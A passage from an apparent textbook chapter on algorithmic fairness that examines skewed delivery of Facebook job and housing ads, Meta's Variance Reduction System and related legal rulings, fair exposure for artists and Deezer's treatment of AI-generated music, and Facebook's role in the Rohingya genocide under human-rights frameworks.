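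The same thing happened with job adverts. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Ali and colleagues say that these figures describe their own adverts, which they ran to get clicks, and can't be generalised to all job adverts. But the experiments show that an employer can target everyone and still reach a lopsided audience without knowing it.

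### What would count as a fair audience

Group fairness means that a chosen statistic is equal, or nearly equal, across groups. For advert delivery, this usually means that each group's share of the people who see an advert should match its share of the people eligible to see it. This is a form of statistical parity.

Suppose 10,000 users, half of them women, are eligible to see an advert. It reaches 1,000 of them once each, including 300 women, so 6% of eligible women see it, compared with 14% of eligible men. Whether this is unfair depends on what the 300 should be compared with. The table's assumptions about qualifications and clicks are again invented.

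| Standard | Women expected among 1,000 viewers | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the eligible audience (50%) | 500 | 200 |
| Share of qualified people, if 40% of them are women | 400 | 100 |
| Share of predicted clicks, if 1.5% of women and 3.5% of men would click | 300 | 0 |

By the last standard, nothing is wrong. An auction for clicks applies roughly this standard, and its weakness is that the predicted clicks come from the system under examination. Qualification is more relevant to a job, but Facebook seldom knows who is qualified, and an advert may be how someone finds out that a trade would suit them. Equal delivery ignores both predicted clicks and qualification, so it will sometimes send adverts to people who have no use for them. Its practical advantage is that an outsider can check it without relying on the platform's predictions of what women want.

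### The settlement and the Variance Reduction System

American regulators chose equal delivery. On 21 June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing adverts, alleging among other things that its delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. Six days later a court approved a settlement, which the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms* summarizes. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act, and agreed to build a system to reduce the disparities in delivery. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing. The settlement covers only housing, but Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts.

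Meta calls it the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. "Variance" here isn't the variance of statistics textbooks. For sex, it is half the sum of the gaps between each group's eligible share and its delivered share:

$$\text{variance}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|\text{eligible share}_g-\text{delivered share}_g\right|$$

In the example this is ½(|0.5 − 0.3| + |0.5 − 0.7|) = 0.20, so a fifth of the showings would have to move from men to women for the shares to match. Meta bases the eligible share on how many adverts of any kind each group in the eligible audience saw over the previous 30 days, rather than the number of people in each group, so heavy Facebook users count for more.

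Once an advert is running, VRS measures its variance at intervals and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids by a multiplier. In the garage's first auction, a multiplier of 1.6 for women would raise the advert's value from 1 cent to 1.6, enough to win. A multiplier of 0.7 for men would also reduce the variance, by lowering the value from 2 cents to 1.4, so that the advert was outbid for men as well as women. The module that chooses the multiplier receives a numerical summary of the potential viewer and the latest variance figure, but not anyone's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as using sex and race directly.

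The settlement sets targets for the proportion of housing adverts that must stay below a given variance:

| Variance no higher than | Adverts with 300 or more showings | Adverts with 1,000 or more showings |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| 5%, by sex | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| 10%, by estimated race | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| 5%, by estimated race | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The example, at 20%, would be among the adverts allowed to miss the limits. If women made up 40% of its viewers, it would just meet the looser limit.

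Guidehouse, a consultancy, checks Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variances from totals that Meta supplies, but has no access to Meta's internal data and runs no adverts of its own.

Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of adverts, identical except that they labelled one of each pair as housing, which switches VRS on. The adverts were for things like golf, hair products and university courses, because Facebook doesn't allow unlabelled housing adverts. Without VRS, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested it. With VRS, it was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. There was less to correct for sex, where variance without VRS was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

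They estimated the eligible shares by averaging the delivery of the adverts with VRS on, which comes close to assuming that the system works. But a separate check supports the estimate. About 43% of the uploaded names that Facebook could match to accounts belonged to Black users, close to the 42% they had estimated from delivery.

So VRS does what the settlement asks, at least for adverts that carry the housing label. It seems to do less for job adverts. The hair-product advert reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without VRS, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with the job or credit label. One advert on three audiences is a small test, but it suggests that Meta holds its voluntary version of VRS to a looser standard. Meta hasn't published targets for that version.

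Equal shares also came at a price. Across all the pairs, adverts with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advert, both groups being compared saw less of it, an outcome known as levelling down. The settlement doesn't forbid this, and it has other loopholes:

- It counts showings, so an advert that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times is perfectly equal.
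- It counts a tiny advert and a huge one alike. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings, so Meta could exempt most of what people see and still meet the 81% target for race. Imana and colleagues don't show that it has done so.

Dividing each $20 budget equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women gave better results, reaching more people in every group than VRS did. The researchers don't offer this as a finished solution. One obvious difficulty is that it openly sorts people by race, which the settlement bars housing advertisers from targeting, so Meta would have to do the sorting itself.

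When it announced the compliance targets in January 2023, the Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026, which has now passed. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no compliance report after December 2024, so it does not show whether Meta still meets the targets.

### The Dutch and French rulings

In Europe the challenge to job adverts came through human-rights and equality bodies. Global Witness, a campaign group, took real vacancies from the website Indeed and advertised them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that in these tests, run across several countries in 2022 and 2023, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% for stereotypically female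 ones such as preschool teacher.

Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organization Bureau Clara Wichmann took these figures to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025 the institute found that Meta's Irish company had discriminated indirectly, meaning that it used a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one sex without adequate justification. Such a finding does not require proof of intent. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, the institute held that the experiments established a presumption of discrimination and that Meta had not refuted it. It also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to neutralize any it finds.

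This case involves both the fairness and human-rights frames. The difference between groups in which job adverts they are shown is a fairness measurement, but it doesn't by itself determine who must act on it. Under indirect discrimination law, that difference shifts the burden of proof to the company, which must then explain or correct it. (Wider human-rights tests are covered under the case of Facebook in Myanmar.) The American settlement sets exact thresholds, but they aren't binding for job adverts. The Dutch ruling does cover job adverts but, according to the law firm, sets no threshold, so Meta has to work out how much skew is too much.

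The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Its decision said that the system treats users "differently because of their gender", as quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The body recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months. Meta rejected the ruling and said it was considering its options, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

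Meta's main public defence is that it doesn't let advertisers target job adverts by gender and that it publishes information about these adverts in its Ad Library. Even if both statements are true, they don't answer the complaint, which was about what Facebook does after the advertiser has made its choices. In the Dutch case, Meta also argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, said in an October 2026 interview, Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that Meta had acknowledged that the algorithm uses data including gender, age, location and interests. Bannor added that the institute found no discrimination by age, although the experiments had shown the adverts to some age groups more than others.

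Neither ruling has the force of a court order. The interview reports no appeal and no change to the algorithm. Bureau Clara Wichmann's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) describes the Dutch decision as a win but announces no further case over job adverts. According to Bannor, the decision was the first in which an equality body confirmed that a large technology company has such a duty of care. That makes it a useful precedent, but another round of test adverts would be needed to find out whether Dutch women are now more likely to see adverts for mechanics' jobs.

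### Measuring race without asking about it

Keeping sex and race out of the system may not prevent skewed delivery, because interests and location carry much of the same information. Facebook tried a similar approach after its earlier settlement with civil-rights groups, with a tool called Special Ad Audiences that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. A later audit, which Imana and colleagues cite, found that demographic bias persisted, and the 2022 settlement made Meta stop using the tool for housing. Checking whether an advert is skewed also requires knowing, or guessing, which group its viewers belong to.

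For sex, Meta uses what people put in their profiles. For race, it estimates from surname and postcode with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method starts from how common each race is among people with a surname, then adjusts for where the person lives:

$$P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname},\text{place})\propto P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname})\times P(\text{place}\mid\text{race})$$

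Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain postcode. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the chance that a person with that name and address is Black is 1.2 / 1.8, or two-thirds. Meta assigns a race when the chance exceeds 50%, so it would count everyone like this as Black and misclassify a third of them. These errors mix the groups together, which can make a real gap in delivery look smaller than it is.

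Meta then protects the estimates with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out an individual's data from them. Meta adds noise both to the figures used to adjust the bids and to those Guidehouse receives, but hasn't disclosed how much. If an auditor's numbers disagreed with Meta's, the company could attribute the difference to noise.

Privacy is a serious concern here, because a register of users' races would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But Imana and colleagues doubt that this noise protects much. The estimation method is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same guess, and the figures go only to an auditor, presumably under strict legal terms.

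Outside researchers face a harder problem because Facebook doesn't report viewers' race. They use public voter records from North Carolina, which list race, to upload lists of Black voters from one set of areas and white voters from another. They then infer viewers' race from the locations Facebook reports. This works only where such records exist. In the Dutch case, the complainants suspected that ethnic origin also affected delivery, but they had results only for sex and age, so the ruling on discrimination could not extend to ethnic origin.

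A regulator could reduce the conflict by giving vetted auditors access to internal data under confidentiality rules, as Imana and colleagues suggest. Some conflict would remain because somebody would still hold estimates of users' race. For job adverts, that seems acceptable because Meta already makes such estimates and nobody could detect racial discrimination without them.

### When the skew matches what people click

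Facebook told users that it tries to show people the adverts "most pertinent to them". If more men than women click on adverts for mechanics' jobs, the system is working as intended when it shows those adverts to more men. This wastes less of the employer's money and shows women fewer adverts they don't want. Judged by predicted interest, VRS makes the system worse, and the 12% rise in cost gives some indication of how much.

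This defence covers only part of the skew. In the price effect that Lambrecht and Tucker found, women missed the adverts because other companies would pay more for their attention, not because of their own preferences. The advertiser had intended the adverts to be gender-neutral, so an alignment researcher who asks whether the system did what its customer wanted would also object to that delivery.

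The two frames conflict when women and men really do differ in which adverts they click. But a click is a weak sign of interest in a job, and an average for women is a poor guide to whether a particular woman would like to repair cars. If Facebook wrongly shows her the vacancy, she loses a second scrolling past it, but if it wrongly hides the vacancy, she may lose the chance of a job, and no click will record the mistake. Because the second error is so much worse, there is good reason to put equal delivery ahead of predicted interest for jobs and housing, even though nobody would insist on it for cosmetics.

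Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off relevance predictions for high-stakes adverts while keeping them for everything else. That would respect what each person says they want, but delivery would barely change if as few people used the setting as chose to hide their like counts. Meta could instead turn the predictions off by default for these adverts. Some of the skew would remain even then, because other advertisers would still outbid those with small budgets for the more expensive users.

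## Music streaming: dividing attention among artists

A recommender can be unfair to the people who supply items as well as to the people who might see them, as with the job adverts. Musicians earn royalties when people play their songs, and few people will play a song that the service never shows them. So when a streaming service ranks songs, it divides listeners' attention, and to some extent royalties, among artists.

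### Exposure in proportion to merit

Attention falls steeply from one position to the next. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give a formula for an item's exposure that allows for rankings that vary from one session to another:

$$\text{exposure}_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the chance that item $i$ appears at position $j$, and $v_j$ is the share of users who look at that position. The values of $v_j$ follow a convention from search research, $1/\log_2(1+j)$, which gives 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.29 for the tenth. A real service would have to measure $v_j$ for its own users.

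They set out several rules for sharing exposure and don't argue that any of them is right everywhere. One rule makes exposure proportional to merit and uses relevance, the chance that someone who sees the item wants it, as the measure of merit:

$$\frac{\text{exposure}_1}{\text{relevance}_1}=\frac{\text{exposure}_2}{\text{relevance}_2}$$

Suppose a service recommends songs by two folk singers, with relevance scores of 0.80 and 0.79. If it always ranks them in that order, the second singer gets 37% less exposure despite being about 1% less relevant. Over 1,000 sessions, the first can expect 800 plays and the second 498.

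Now suppose the service alternates them. Each has an average exposure of 0.815, and the expected plays become 652 and 644. The cost to the listener is the drop in relevance weighted by position:

$$\text{Usual order: } 1(0.80)+0.63(0.79)\approx 1.298$$

$$\text{Swapped: } 1(0.79)+0.63(0.80)=1.294$$

That is a loss of about 0.3% in each swapped session, and nothing in the others. (Strict proportionality would put the first singer on top in about 51% of sessions.)

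If the second singer's relevance is only 0.40, the same swap takes the total from 1.052 to 0.904, a loss of 14%. The second singer has half the relevance of the first but already gets 63% as much exposure, so the proportional rule doesn't require the swap, and only a rule of equal exposure would.

Singh and Joachims make the same point with six job applicants, three men with relevance of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking by relevance puts all the men first. Under the paper's weights, the women then get about 45% less exposure on average, although the figure in its text is 30%. In a nearly identical example, equalizing the two groups' exposure reduced weighted relevance for employers by only 0.4%. The reduction would be far larger if one group's relevance were close to zero, because the equal-exposure rule ignores relevance.

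No single ranking can give two equally good artists the same position. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) therefore applies the proportional rule to running totals. The system records how much attention and relevance each supplier has accumulated, then moves up those whose attention is furthest behind their relevance, as long as the quality of the new ranking stays above a set minimum. When all the suppliers were equally relevant, reordering did not reduce ranking quality for users. When relevance fell off exponentially and only the top position got attention, no reordering was possible even with the minimum set at half the original quality.

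Both papers take relevance as given, although in practice a model predicts it. A new singer with few plays may have a low relevance score because the model has little data about them, and proportional exposure would then preserve the mistake. Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention where a ranking may be biased and nobody can confidently correct the bias. They also leave open what counts as one supplier. If the system adds up relevance by record label, a label with a thousand artists is entitled to far more exposure than a singer who releases music alone, and they say whether that is fair is a policy question.

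### What fairness to artists costs listeners

Multi-sided, or multistakeholder, recommendation weighs the interests of suppliers and other parties alongside those of users. In the hypothetical music service that Burke and colleagues describe, these parties include labels that want to plan releases and concert venues that want to know whom to book. The company may earn more by favouring popular artists, at the expense of lesser-known ones trying to build an audience. Burke and colleagues note that Spotify tells users, at the bottom of a page about recommendations, that its recommendations may be influenced by what content costs and whether the company can monetize it. They consider this kind of disclosure rare in the industry.

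In 2018 Rishabh Mehrotra and four co-authors published an early study of these trade-offs at Spotify. The figures below come from slides by Mehrotra and Carterette (2020), *KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 4*, which measure fairness by the diversity of artists in a set of recommendations rather than by proportional exposure.

| Policy | Loss of relevance | Loss of artist diversity | Change in satisfaction |
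|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0% | 69.1% | 0% |
| Diversity only | 57.7% | 0% | −32.2% |
| Fixed mix, 70% weight on relevance | 9.8% | 42.7% | −10.2% |
| Diversity, with a minimum relevance of 0.7 | 7.8% | 51.7% | +4.4% |
| Diversity adjusted to each listener's taste for it | 21.2% | 15.0% | +12.1% |

Very few sets scored high on both relevance and diversity, so some conflict was unavoidable. Yet the policy that adjusted to each listener lowered predicted relevance by a fifth and raised satisfaction by 12%. This suggests that predicted relevance was a poor proxy for what listeners enjoyed, and that the 14% loss in the example with two singers could overstate the harm. But the researchers estimated these effects by counterfactual evaluation, which uses past data to estimate what a different policy would have done, and the results are too old to describe Spotify today. According to the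 slides, a varied listening history also did not predict how receptive someone would be to unfamiliar recommendations, so a service can't simply recommend new artists to its most eclectic listeners.

More recent work is less encouraging about long lists. *Equity by Design* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) tested an earlier finding that recommenders can be fair to suppliers without serving users worse. For example, if 1,000 listeners each get one song, 10 artists can each reach 100 people while every listener still gets a favourite. On film ratings, Amazon reviews and synthetic data, guaranteeing every supplier a minimum number of recommendations left users almost no worse off when each user got one item. When each user got ten, the strictest guarantee lowered average relevance by 15–25%. The further down their lists people go, the less they want what remains, and the loss is greater when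 everyone likes the same few suppliers.

Part of the "free" result may be trivial. The film data had 943 users and 1,680 films. If the study used all of it, one recommendation per user couldn't guarantee every film even one showing, so the rule would have required nothing. The study also treats all ten places as equally visible, so it leaves out the differences in position that the two singers were competing over.

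Seputis and colleagues found that moderate guarantees could raise simulated sales, partly because they spread demand before popular items sold out. That benefit has no obvious counterpart in streaming, where songs can't sell out. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) provides live evidence that users gain from a wide range of suppliers. It compared viewers whose stories came from 70% of a platform's creators with viewers whose stories came from 10%. With fewer creators, views of new or little-seen stories fell by 1.2%, but completed views fell by 19%. A company may therefore have a commercial reason to keep small artists in the pool, though not necessarily to give them equal exposure.

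None of these methods gives a newcomer a reliable relevance score. In *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) propose showing each early user two creators, covering every possible pair in both orders. With three creators there are six ordered pairs. If 100 users see each pair, and users follow the first creator they see and the second only if they prefer that one, the best creator ends up with 400 followers, the next with 300 and the last with 200, so early luck no longer decides who becomes popular.

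In simulations that continued after this opening phase, each creator got a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs, compared with minimums of 57% when the system recommended creators by popularity and 58% when it chose at random. A fair outcome meant, for example, that the third-best creator ranked no lower than third in followers. User satisfaction didn't suffer. However, the simulated users all agreed on who was best, unlike real listeners, and the benefit shrank on platforms where some creators already had an unfair lead. The number of pairs also grows quickly, to 999,000 for 1,000 artists, so the method suits a small genre better than a whole catalogue.

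### Why Deezer stopped recommending AI-generated music

Guaranteeing exposure to every supplier gives people a reason to create more suppliers. *Deezer Just Rolled Out the World's First AI Music Tagging System* (Jaime.Deezer, 2025) reports that the French streaming service Deezer received just over 20,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2025, about 18% of uploads. By October 2026 the number was nearly 90,000, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to the company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). If Deezer promised each new track 100 showings, these uploads would receive nearly 9 million a day, and anyone could claim more by using a script to upload more tracks.

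Deezer does the opposite. It labels the tracks it detects and excludes them from algorithmic recommendations and editors' playlists. By August 2026, this had affected over 42 million tracks. Listeners can still find them by searching, though a setting due before the end of 2026 will let listeners remove them from search as well. There is no general ban on uploading such music, and Deezer says that removing it or withholding payment would need careful consideration. The policy therefore works like an extreme demotion of a type of content that the platform still allows.

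Fraud is Deezer's most concrete reason. Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Typically, a fraudster uploads tracks and has software play them to collect royalties. In TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers*, Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, says the target is people who generate thousands of songs and upload them in batches.

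A fraudster's software can play a track without any recommendation, so Deezer's more direct defence is to exclude manipulated streams from royalty payments, whether a person or a machine made the music. Leaving AI tracks out of recommendations makes mass uploading less profitable, because it is harder to add real listeners to the fake ones, but it also affects uploaders who have cheated nobody. A rule aimed only at fraud would look at how an account uploads and who is playing its songs.

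The policy makes more sense as protection for human artists. Deezer calls it a first step towards keeping AI tracks from diluting the royalty pool, the money a service divides among rights holders. An AI song that a real person enjoys takes money from that pool just as a fraudulent one does. Deezer cites an estimate, from a study it took part in, that nearly 25% of creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028.

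Protecting human artists in this way departs from the proportional rule. If the folk song with relevance 0.79 were AI-generated, it would get no recommendations for being 1% less relevant. Someone could defend that by counting human work as part of merit, or by arguing that AI companies should first pay the musicians whose recordings trained their models. Both arguments are about what artists deserve, which data about listeners' preferences can't settle.

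Deezer also appeals to what listeners want. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports on a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries. Among those who use streaming services, 72% want to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music and 41% would like to filter it out, but 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. These answers support labels and a switch better than one rule for everyone. Deezer's announcement of the switch mentions no way for curious listeners to get recommendations for AI tracks. The music's low share of streams doesn't show that people dislike it, because Deezer's policy keeps it out of their recommendations. Deezer commissioned the poll and sells its detection technology to other companies.

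### Musicians who use AI

Deezer's policy covers only fully AI-generated tracks, but many musicians use AI for part of a song. A survey by the distributor Ditto Music, cited in *Dream machine* (2026), found that 48% of artists use AI to make music. Listeners seem to care how artists use it. In the Deezer poll, 45% said it was acceptable for their favourite artist to produce, mix or master tracks with AI, while 54% said it was unacceptable for the artist to create a full track with little human involvement. A singer who writes a song and performs it over an AI-generated band falls between these two cases.

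Detection software may not recognize music that is part human and part AI. In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues at Deezer (2026) took 150 songs with separate recordings of the vocals and the accompaniment. To imitate AI-generated parts, they passed one or both recordings through a neural codec, which leaves traces like those of a music generator, and mixed the song again. A detector trained to separate real tracks from fully generated ones made no mistakes on songs that were entirely one or the other. When the vocals and accompaniment were mixed at equal volume, it classed 98.67% of songs with human vocals and AI accompaniment as fully generated, and 55.33% of those with AI vocals and human accompaniment. This is probably because the detector relies on traces at high frequencies, where drums and other percussion tend to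 dominate.

These rates come from simulated mixes and a research detector, so they may not hold for the tool Deezer uses on its catalogue. Deezer (2026) gives that tool's accuracy as 99.8%, but the figure is for fully AI-generated music and doesn't show how the tool would classify the singer with the AI band. Rigaud and colleagues built a better method that judges vocals and accompaniment separately, but it still had the most trouble telling human vocals over AI accompaniment from a fully generated song.

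As with job adverts, wrongly hiding an item does more harm than wrongly showing it. A listener can skip an unwanted AI song, but a musician whose work is wrongly flagged as AI-generated disappears from everyone's recommendations. Deezer couldn't have people check 90,000 tracks a day, but it could have them check a track when its maker appeals against the flag.

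## Facebook in Myanmar: a platform judged by human-rights standards

Most of the harms in the earlier cases fell on people who use a platform or supply its content. In Myanmar, the people with the most at stake were the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in the west of the country, and the danger to them came from what other people posted and read. Asking users whether they liked their feeds would not have revealed this danger. It counts under the human-rights frame because people have rights whether or not they use the product.

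### The violence of 2016 to 2018

In October 2016 Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine State. About 87,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in the first wave, according to *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026). More than 700,000 people fled in a second wave, which began on 25 August 2017 after a Rohingya armed group attacked police and army posts.

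On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports that the court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. The six dissenting judges did not doubt that the army had committed serious violations, but they thought forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain its conduct.

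The army used Facebook throughout. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examines 43 pages from the second half of 2017. Most of the pages had no visible link to the army, and some carried celebrity news. Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* reports a total of 10,485 items containing hate speech. Solomon notes that the commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers.

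The court treated this campaign as part of the circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent. But it rejected, by 14 votes to one, a separate claim that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide. It accepted that they encouraged hatred and violence, but was not satisfied that they called directly for genocide or that their authors had that specific intent. The court only hears disputes between states, so it made no finding about the conduct of Facebook's parent company, Meta.

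### What states and companies owe

Human-rights treaties bind states. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, also set out what companies should do. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by businesses. Companies have a responsibility to respect rights, which means avoiding harm and dealing with any harm they are involved in, even where national law doesn't require it. Victims should also have access to a remedy, through the courts or other means. The principles create no new obligations in international law.

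A company's responsibility for a harm depends on how it is involved. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop doing so and help repair the damage. If its product is only "directly linked" to a harm someone else causes, it should try to prevent or reduce the harm, but the principles don't require it to provide a remedy.

A company is supposed to carry out due diligence to find out which harms it is involved in. It assesses its actual and possible effects on people's rights, acts on the findings, checks whether the action worked and reports on it. The first step, a human-rights impact assessment, usually includes interviews with the people who might be harmed.

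When a company can't address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how hard it is to put right). If Facebook wrongly deleted a million holiday photographs, the scope would be wide, but the company could restore them. Nobody can undo a killing, so even a modest risk of contributing to killings should come first.

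A worldwide average can hide a risk of this kind. Suppose 1% of users live in one country, and hate speech there rises from 0.05% of views to 0.5%. The platform-wide figure rises from 0.05% to about 0.055%.

### What the UN mission and BSR found

The Human Rights Council set up the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar in 2017. In March 2018 the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, spoke of the "determining role" of social media in the conflict, as Time reported. The mission's final report, later that year, was more careful, calling the role of social media "significant" and Facebook a "useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate, in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It also described the company's response as slow and ineffective.

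But the mission did not determine how far posts had led to violence, and said this must be examined independently and thoroughly. It regretted that Facebook could not provide hate speech figures for Myanmar alone, which outsiders needed to judge the company's response.

Facebook had meanwhile commissioned and paid for an assessment by BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit consultancy, which did the work between May and September 2018 and kept editorial control. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) uses a method based on the UN Guiding Principles and concludes that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Facebook agreed in a statement, *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), and added that BSR thought the company was now taking the right corrective action.

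Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objects that the press took this for an admission of guilt, although the assessment gave a different picture. BSR acknowledged that nobody fully understood how posts related to offline harm, and it did not test what News Feed's ranking had contributed. BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) attributes the danger to "a minority of users" in a country with low digital literacy and little rule of law. These users may have been a minority, but they included the army, and BSR's explanation puts most of the causes outside the company.

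### Hosting posts and recommending them

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) based its case mainly on how Facebook ranked posts. It argued that because Facebook earned money from attention, its algorithms favoured posts that provoked strong reactions, which in Myanmar included incitement against the Rohingya. In Amnesty's view, Facebook therefore actively promoted these posts as well as storing them. Amnesty concluded that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the harm and owed survivors a remedy.

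The distinction between hosting and recommending matters because the Guiding Principles set out degrees of company involvement in abuse. A company that only hosts a hateful page looks more like one linked to someone else's abuse through its product, while one that recommends the page to people who never asked for it has more plainly contributed to the abuse. Hosting can also become a contribution if the company ignores warnings for long enough, an argument Amnesty made too. Amnesty reports that in mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin.

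The evidence on moderation is much better than the evidence on ranking. Amnesty relied partly on internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked. In one from 2019, staff wrote that they had compelling evidence that virality, recommendations and optimizing for engagement helped hate speech to flourish. Another, from 2020, discussed a video of U Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Rohingya speeches. More than 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests another video after someone watches one. That figure is direct evidence that the recommender could spread such material, but it covers only one video, about three years after the worst violence.

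The points system for "meaningful social interactions" can't fill the gap either. Facebook introduced it in January 2018, so European parties' complaints about it are weak evidence about Rakhine in August 2017.

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The army ran pages that spread hate speech in 2017 | UN investigators' analysis and the court's judgment | Documented |
| Facebook moderated Burmese posts badly | The UN mission, BSR and Facebook's own admission | Documented |
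| Facebook favoured posts likely to get engagement | Company statements and leaked documents | Documented in general |
| Recommendations spread anti-Rohingya material | Leaked document from 2020 | Documented for one video |
| Ranking greatly enlarged the audience for hate speech in 2017 | The general design, and evidence from other years and countries | Inferred |
| The larger audience led to more violence | The order of events and survivors' accounts | Inferred, without a measurement |

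The first of the two inferences seems likely to be right, at least in direction, because a system that promoted provocative posts elsewhere would probably have done the same in Myanmar. The size of the effect is harder to judge, since many people had chosen to follow the army's pages and would have seen some of the posts in a chronological feed. Viewing logs from 2017 could show how much the ranking added. Facebook (2018) wrote, in a later addition to its announcement of BSR's findings, that it had preserved data in 2018 and had begun giving it to UN investigators.

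The second inference is harder to test. *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024) argues that most accounts of Facebook's role cover only posts that portray the Rohingya negatively, although other content and conduct may also help cause violence. If so, even a perfect record of how hate speech spread would leave out part of Facebook's role.

A company carrying out due diligence is supposed to act on the risk of severe harm, even before its own contribution is known, and the warnings about Myanmar were enough to show that risk. The missing evidence of what Facebook contributed matters more to a claim for compensation, where the claimant has to prove it.

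### The claims against Meta

Two Rohingya women sued Meta in California on behalf of a wider group, asking for at least $150 billion. They said Facebook's design was defective mainly because it promoted toxic posts when people reacted to them, and because the likes and comments then rewarded the users who wrote those posts, so they wrote more. The complaint concerned an algorithm that dated from 2009.

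A district court dismissed the case because the women had sued too late. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), decided on 28 April, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It relied on Section 230, a 1996 US law that bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The women argued that they were suing over the product, not the posts. The judges replied that their earlier decisions count recommending posts as publishing. They also found no plausible allegation that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others. Amnesty's argument depends on the distinction between hosting and recommending, which therefore made no difference to the ruling.

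The court never considered whether the women's account of Facebook was true. A third complaint, that people could report posts only through an English interface, might have fared better under a 2025 precedent, but the women's lawyers had not pursued it properly on appeal. The women also asked the court to apply Myanmar's law, but their expert could find no Myanmar case about a social media company.

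All three judges thought that their court's precedents had extended Section 230 too far. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge Fletcher, wrote that recommending content is more like the work of a marketer or matchmaker than a publisher's, and urged the full court to reconsider. The plaintiffs asked for that rehearing, and Meta opposed it in June, according to Curley (2026) in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. In December 2026 Solomon wrote that nobody had yet held Meta accountable. The International Court of Justice did order Myanmar to allow displaced Rohingya to return and to restore their property or compensate them.

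### When a platform may limit speech

Human-rights law also protects the people who post. The UN mission recommended that platforms in Myanmar base their moderation on it and respect users' freedom of expression and privacy, in a passage that Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report* reproduces. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a limit on expression has to pass a test with several parts:

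- Legality: a clear, public rule allows the limit, so that people can know in advance what they may say.
- Legitimate aim: the limit protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
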